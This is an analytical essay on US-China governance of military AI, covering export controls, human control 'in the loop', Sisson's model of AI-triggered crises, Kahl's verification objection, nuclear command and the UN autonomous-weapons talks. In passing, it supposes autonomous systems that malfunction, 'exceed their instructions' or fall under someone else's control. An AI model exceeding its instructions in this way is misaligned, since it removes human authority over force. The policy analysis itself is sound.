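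One reply is that talks are a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control officer at the U.S. embassy in Beijing, argued that talks show Americans where China is succeeding and failing with AI. This is true, but Chinese officials also learn from the talks, so this is a reason for Washington to hold them only if Americans learn more than they give away.

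MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no concessions on either side and no discussion of export controls. This is a better reply to the worry about chips, because neither side would have anything to trade. It would also limit what the talks could achieve, because a government that restrained itself voluntarily could change its mind without breaking a promise.

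Hass said that seven years of Track II meetings had taught him that progress is "jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. That may be true, but it could also excuse any number of fruitless meetings. A more useful test came from the October event, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two good results for the November talks: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

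### Export controls and the idea of a race

Brookings scholars differ in emphasis on whether export controls are a good policy, a question that keeping them out of the talks does not settle. Chan thinks the controls work in the short run, because Chinese laboratories have less computing power and find it harder to train large models. He wants the United States to keep its lead in some narrow areas, such as cyber capabilities. But he argues that over a longer period the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry, link more of its weaker chips together and make its models more efficient. He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, but adequate chips could still run AI on a large scale.

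Edelman is more worried about the long-run effect of American restrictions. He asks whether they were a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing and gave Xi the domestic support he needed for such an expensive program, though he concedes that nobody may ever know.

Recent figures fit the view that the controls have not stopped China from catching up. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. But benchmark scores do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which is where a chip shortage would hurt most, and they provide little information about military use.

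Trump administration officials often describe the competition as a race. Chan and Edelman both think the word oversimplifies, but they disagree somewhat about China. Chan says American companies are racing one another toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, while China mostly wants to spread AI through its factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman agrees that China focuses on applications, but he thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China", while in the United States it serves mainly to justify policies after the fact.

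Both also expect the lead to vary by field, with the United States ahead in frontier research. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots and autonomous drones, because it makes most of the parts and has the factories to test the machines in. This may matter more to military planners than the contest over chatbots, given how much of the fighting in Ukraine now relies on cheap drones.

On the narrower question of whether there is an *arms* race, Meserole said in the 2025 webinar that the answer depends on the definition, and that he cared more about whether each side understood what the other was trying to do. Schneider offered a definition from political science, under which states are in an arms race when they use technology in ways that make their intentions less certain or make attacking more attractive. By that definition, a drone swarm built for a surprise attack is part of an arms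 race, but AI for medicine is not, however hard the two countries compete over it.

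## Which military uses of AI can be governed

Specialists usually describe the degree of human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without supervision.

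Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which Brookings published in 2025, includes replies from three other members of the Track II dialogue, all giving their own views. One of them, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao, argues that the degree of human control should depend on the task. He would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would let some surveillance and logistics systems gradually operate with humans out of the loop, if the systems were reliable and people could trace afterward what they had done.

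In many systems that supposedly have a human in or on the loop, Sun writes, the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants militaries to be able to demonstrate that the control is real. A military could test this itself by inserting wrong targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject, but it would be much less willing to show a rival the results.

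### The latest proposals

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries should accept. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) described the proposals that Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made that month.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not know whether the rival government had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health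 care, and he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy.

These rules address accidents, so a president could still order an AI-enabled attack on the other side's nuclear command without breaking them. The rules could also make a real malfunction more dangerous. If both governments had promised that a human would authorize every such attack, the victim of an accidental one would have more reason to assume it was deliberate.

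Jiang's proposed hotline for AI incidents is a partial answer. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military line during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A call might therefore go unanswered until after an exchange of automated cyberattacks, which could be over in minutes.

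Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, and negotiating them would also be awkward. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it.

### Sisson's model of a crisis

Sisson's 2025 article is about how to choose what to regulate. She distinguishes governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. Human authorization is a governance measure, while a hotline is mostly a preparedness measure.

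Her subject is the "AI-powered military crisis", a confrontation between states that begins with the failure or use of an AI-enabled military system. It has four phases, which one of Jiang's examples illustrates:

1. **Initiation:** a country's defensive AI wrongly classifies some network activity as hostile.
2. **Action:** it responds automatically against the other country's network.
3. **Effect:** the other country loses a system it depends on.
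4. **Response:** that country takes the loss for an attack and retaliates, perhaps with AI of its own, which can start the cycle again.

A crisis can begin with one of three kinds of technical failure: an error in the model that engineers can identify, an error they can't identify because the model is opaque or malicious, or a signal distorted by something in the natural world, including space. Sisson also lists four kinds of government use, sorted by intent and effect. A government can disrupt another country's system (by corrupting its data or flooding it, for example) or destroy it, and it can do either intentionally or through an accidental or unauthorized act.

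The last category is hard to distinguish from technical failure, especially for a rival. Other states see only the action and its effect, so they have to guess how the action was initiated, which is what they most need to know before they respond.

Governments cannot regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson offers three ways to set priorities. The most familiar is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its harm. Some invented numbers show the difficulty:

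| Invented case | Probability | Harm | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone error | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| False nuclear warning | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 |
| False nuclear warning, lower estimate | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

The false warning is five times as urgent as the drone error if its probability is one in 1,000, but only half as urgent if its probability is one in 10,000. The two are equally urgent at one in 5,000, and nobody has the data to say whether the true probability is higher or lower than that. Sisson herself says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of these crises.

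Her other two methods avoid that number. Governments could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, but a count treats likely and far-fetched scenarios alike, and an analyst can raise it by splitting one scenario into several. They could instead start with the technologies closest to military use. Sun considers this the most practical method, though it might miss an immature technology that suddenly becomes usable. He would regulate the mature systems first and monitor the others.

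In the invented example, starting with mature technology would probably put the drone first, while ranking by harm alone would put the nuclear warning first. Sisson concedes that there is no basis for thinking one method will work better than another. Harm seems the better place to start, because Washington and Beijing can agree that a nuclear war would be worse than a drone accident without agreeing on how likely either is.

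### Kahl's objection

Colin Kahl praises the model but thinks that a harder problem comes after governments have chosen their priorities. His argument has four steps:

1. Research on past agreements suggests that arms control is especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.
2. AI software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattacks, is likely to be in civilian as well as military networks.
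3. Even within the armed forces, a drone or satellite that uses AI is extremely difficult to distinguish from one that does not.
4. Checking compliance would therefore require so much access that it could expose real weaknesses or help spies, and one or both governments may refuse.

Military AI is harder to inspect than the weapons covered in the center's older work on arms control. In *The Opportunity* (2012), Steven Pifer and Michael O'Hanlon proposed further cuts to American and Russian nuclear arms. Robert Einhorn's 2014 Brookings report on a nuclear agreement with Iran discussed limits on uranium enrichment. Neither work is about AI, and both concern things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and centrifuges. But an inspector who counts drones learns nothing about their software, which the owner can change the next day.

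Frank Rose, a former State Department official, addressed a problem closer to AI in a 2018 Brookings paper on outer space, where he favored norms of behavior. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it, so its behavior is easier to judge than its purpose.

Kahl's objection is strong against limits on what weapons contain but much weaker against rules about what armed forces visibly do. He doesn't think the task is hopeless, and he suggests eight measures. Three would mostly produce documents: a joint list of AI failures and incidents, shared definitions of dangerous actions, and an exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not code. Two would create routines. The governments would notify each other of exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems and report the safety lessons afterward, and they would follow standard procedures for communicating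 when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects.

Under the rest, the two sides would promise not to use AI to fake official communications, and they would agree on ways to verify text and voices. They would require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane. They would also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications.

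A rival could often use satellites and ships to check whether the notice of a drone exercise was accurate. The promise about encounters is harder to check, because if a drone fires on a patrol plane, the victim cannot tell whether anyone approved the shot. Kahl's objection therefore applies to his own most ambitious measures, though they could still change the orders and training that each military gives its people.

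### The Chinese replies and Sisson's answer

Sun wants more technical detail and more political measures. He argues that militaries should log AI errors by type and impact, and regularly report cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected. This would produce some of the data missing from the risk calculation, but a log of failures would also reveal a weapon's weaknesses, so each military would probably keep its own secret. At the political level, he wants red lines, advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations, with binding legal arrangements possible later.

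Xiao Qian of CISS (Qian Xiao in Western name order) sees the problem as a "security dilemma", in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as safety principles and best practices. In the reply, Xiao writes at length about American export controls and alliances but much less about what China's armed forces are building.

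In Kahl's example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals despite trusting each other very little. But they could count each other's missiles, which made trust less necessary. If Kahl is right that AI is hard to inspect, Xiao has a better case for trust than the reply makes.

Sisson accepts that her model leaves out technical detail and politics. She says she wrote it because most discussion of the subject is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on. It is meant to help people from both countries prepare "when the time is right", rather than to prove or predict anything. That is a fair defense of a simple model, but it means the model has to be judged by whether officials use it, and they have not yet said that they do.

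In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Caitlin Talmadge used Cold War evidence to argue that new technology is more often a means to escalation that states already want than an independent cause of it. Sisson's category of intentional use allows for this. But if Talmadge is right, better software would prevent fewer crises than one might expect from the list of technical failures.

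### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warnings and either order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The 2024 Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, humans in the loop have historically also checked and analyzed information from warning and communications systems and dealt with technical problems. A president could keep the 2024 promise and still base the decision on a false warning that software had produced and nobody had checked.

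In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system wrongly reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and untested, and he did not pass the alert up the chain of command. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what he would have done if a modern AI system had shown him dozens of simultaneous, high-confidence alerts. He might have believed them, though a better system might have compared several sensors and never raised the alarm. The case shows that a human check depends on the person having time and a reason to doubt the system, and an officer who has watched a system work well for years has less reason to doubt it.

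Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered this field. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up power over those decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. But Baptista and Chen report that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs in February 2026 that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says the United States, China and Russia are all doing so "at speed".

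These accounts are compatible if AI is entering warning, analysis and communications while leaders keep the launch decision. In that case, leaders give up almost nothing by keeping the existing promise, and the useful agreements would cover the steps before that decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests agreements on human involvement with early-warning systems. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* likewise called for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kahl's objection fully applies here, because few secrets matter more to a nuclear power than how its warning system works.

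His proposed ban on AI interference with nuclear command is stricter than Sisson's and Jiang's 2026 proposals, which would restrict only attacks that no human had ordered. But the victim of a cyberattack may not be able to tell whether AI carried it out. A ban on all interference, with or without AI, would remove that question. It would not solve a problem Sun raises, which is that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A commander who attacked a satellite to win a conventional battle could also blind the other side's nuclear command.

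Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have more potential than other AI or nuclear agreements. Traditional nuclear arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended that year without consensus.

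### The Political Declaration

The main US attempt to set wider rules is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in 2023. Governments that endorse it voluntarily promise, among other things, to test their systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 dropped that clause. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

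The Trump administration has not withdrawn from it, but the Irregular Warfare Center says it appears to be receiving little attention. A separate series of international summits on military AI has produced its own declarations. The United States and China declined to join the one from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

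In the 2025 exchange, Sisson and Kahl make bilateral proposals and mention neither the Political Declaration nor the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Chinese contributors look to the United Nations, Sun for baseline principles and Xiao for an authoritative international mechanism.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions are made by consensus, so one country can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

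By September, American and Russian diplomats had reportedly removed several safeguards from the draft, including human review of targets chosen by AI, according to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) traces the account to *The Washington Post*, which cited documents and three people familiar with the negotiations.

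At the review conference in Geneva in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

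ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, since any country can also block the final text. In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN had started a wider initiative on military AI.

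### Voluntary norms or a treaty

The United States opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons and supports voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Governments can adopt guidelines quickly, without Russia's consent, and revise them as the technology changes. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that he told an audience at Tsinghua that countries already broadly agree on the main principles, including human control over the use of force. He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. A moratorium would also require a way to detect when a country had crossed a threshold.

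The Political Declaration is also the best argument against relying on guidelines, because the government that wrote it had apparently lost interest within three years, after one change of president. A treaty would be harder to neglect and would give courts, legislatures and arms exporters a rule to apply.

The problem Kahl raises would make such a treaty hard to verify, but states have accepted weapons bans without inspections before. A 1995 protocol to the same convention prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently and has no inspection system. That ban was easier to accept because armies wanted those lasers less than they now want autonomous drones, especially for use where jamming cuts the link to a human pilot.

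Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. Many other countries joined and destroyed their stocks, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because they feared Russia.
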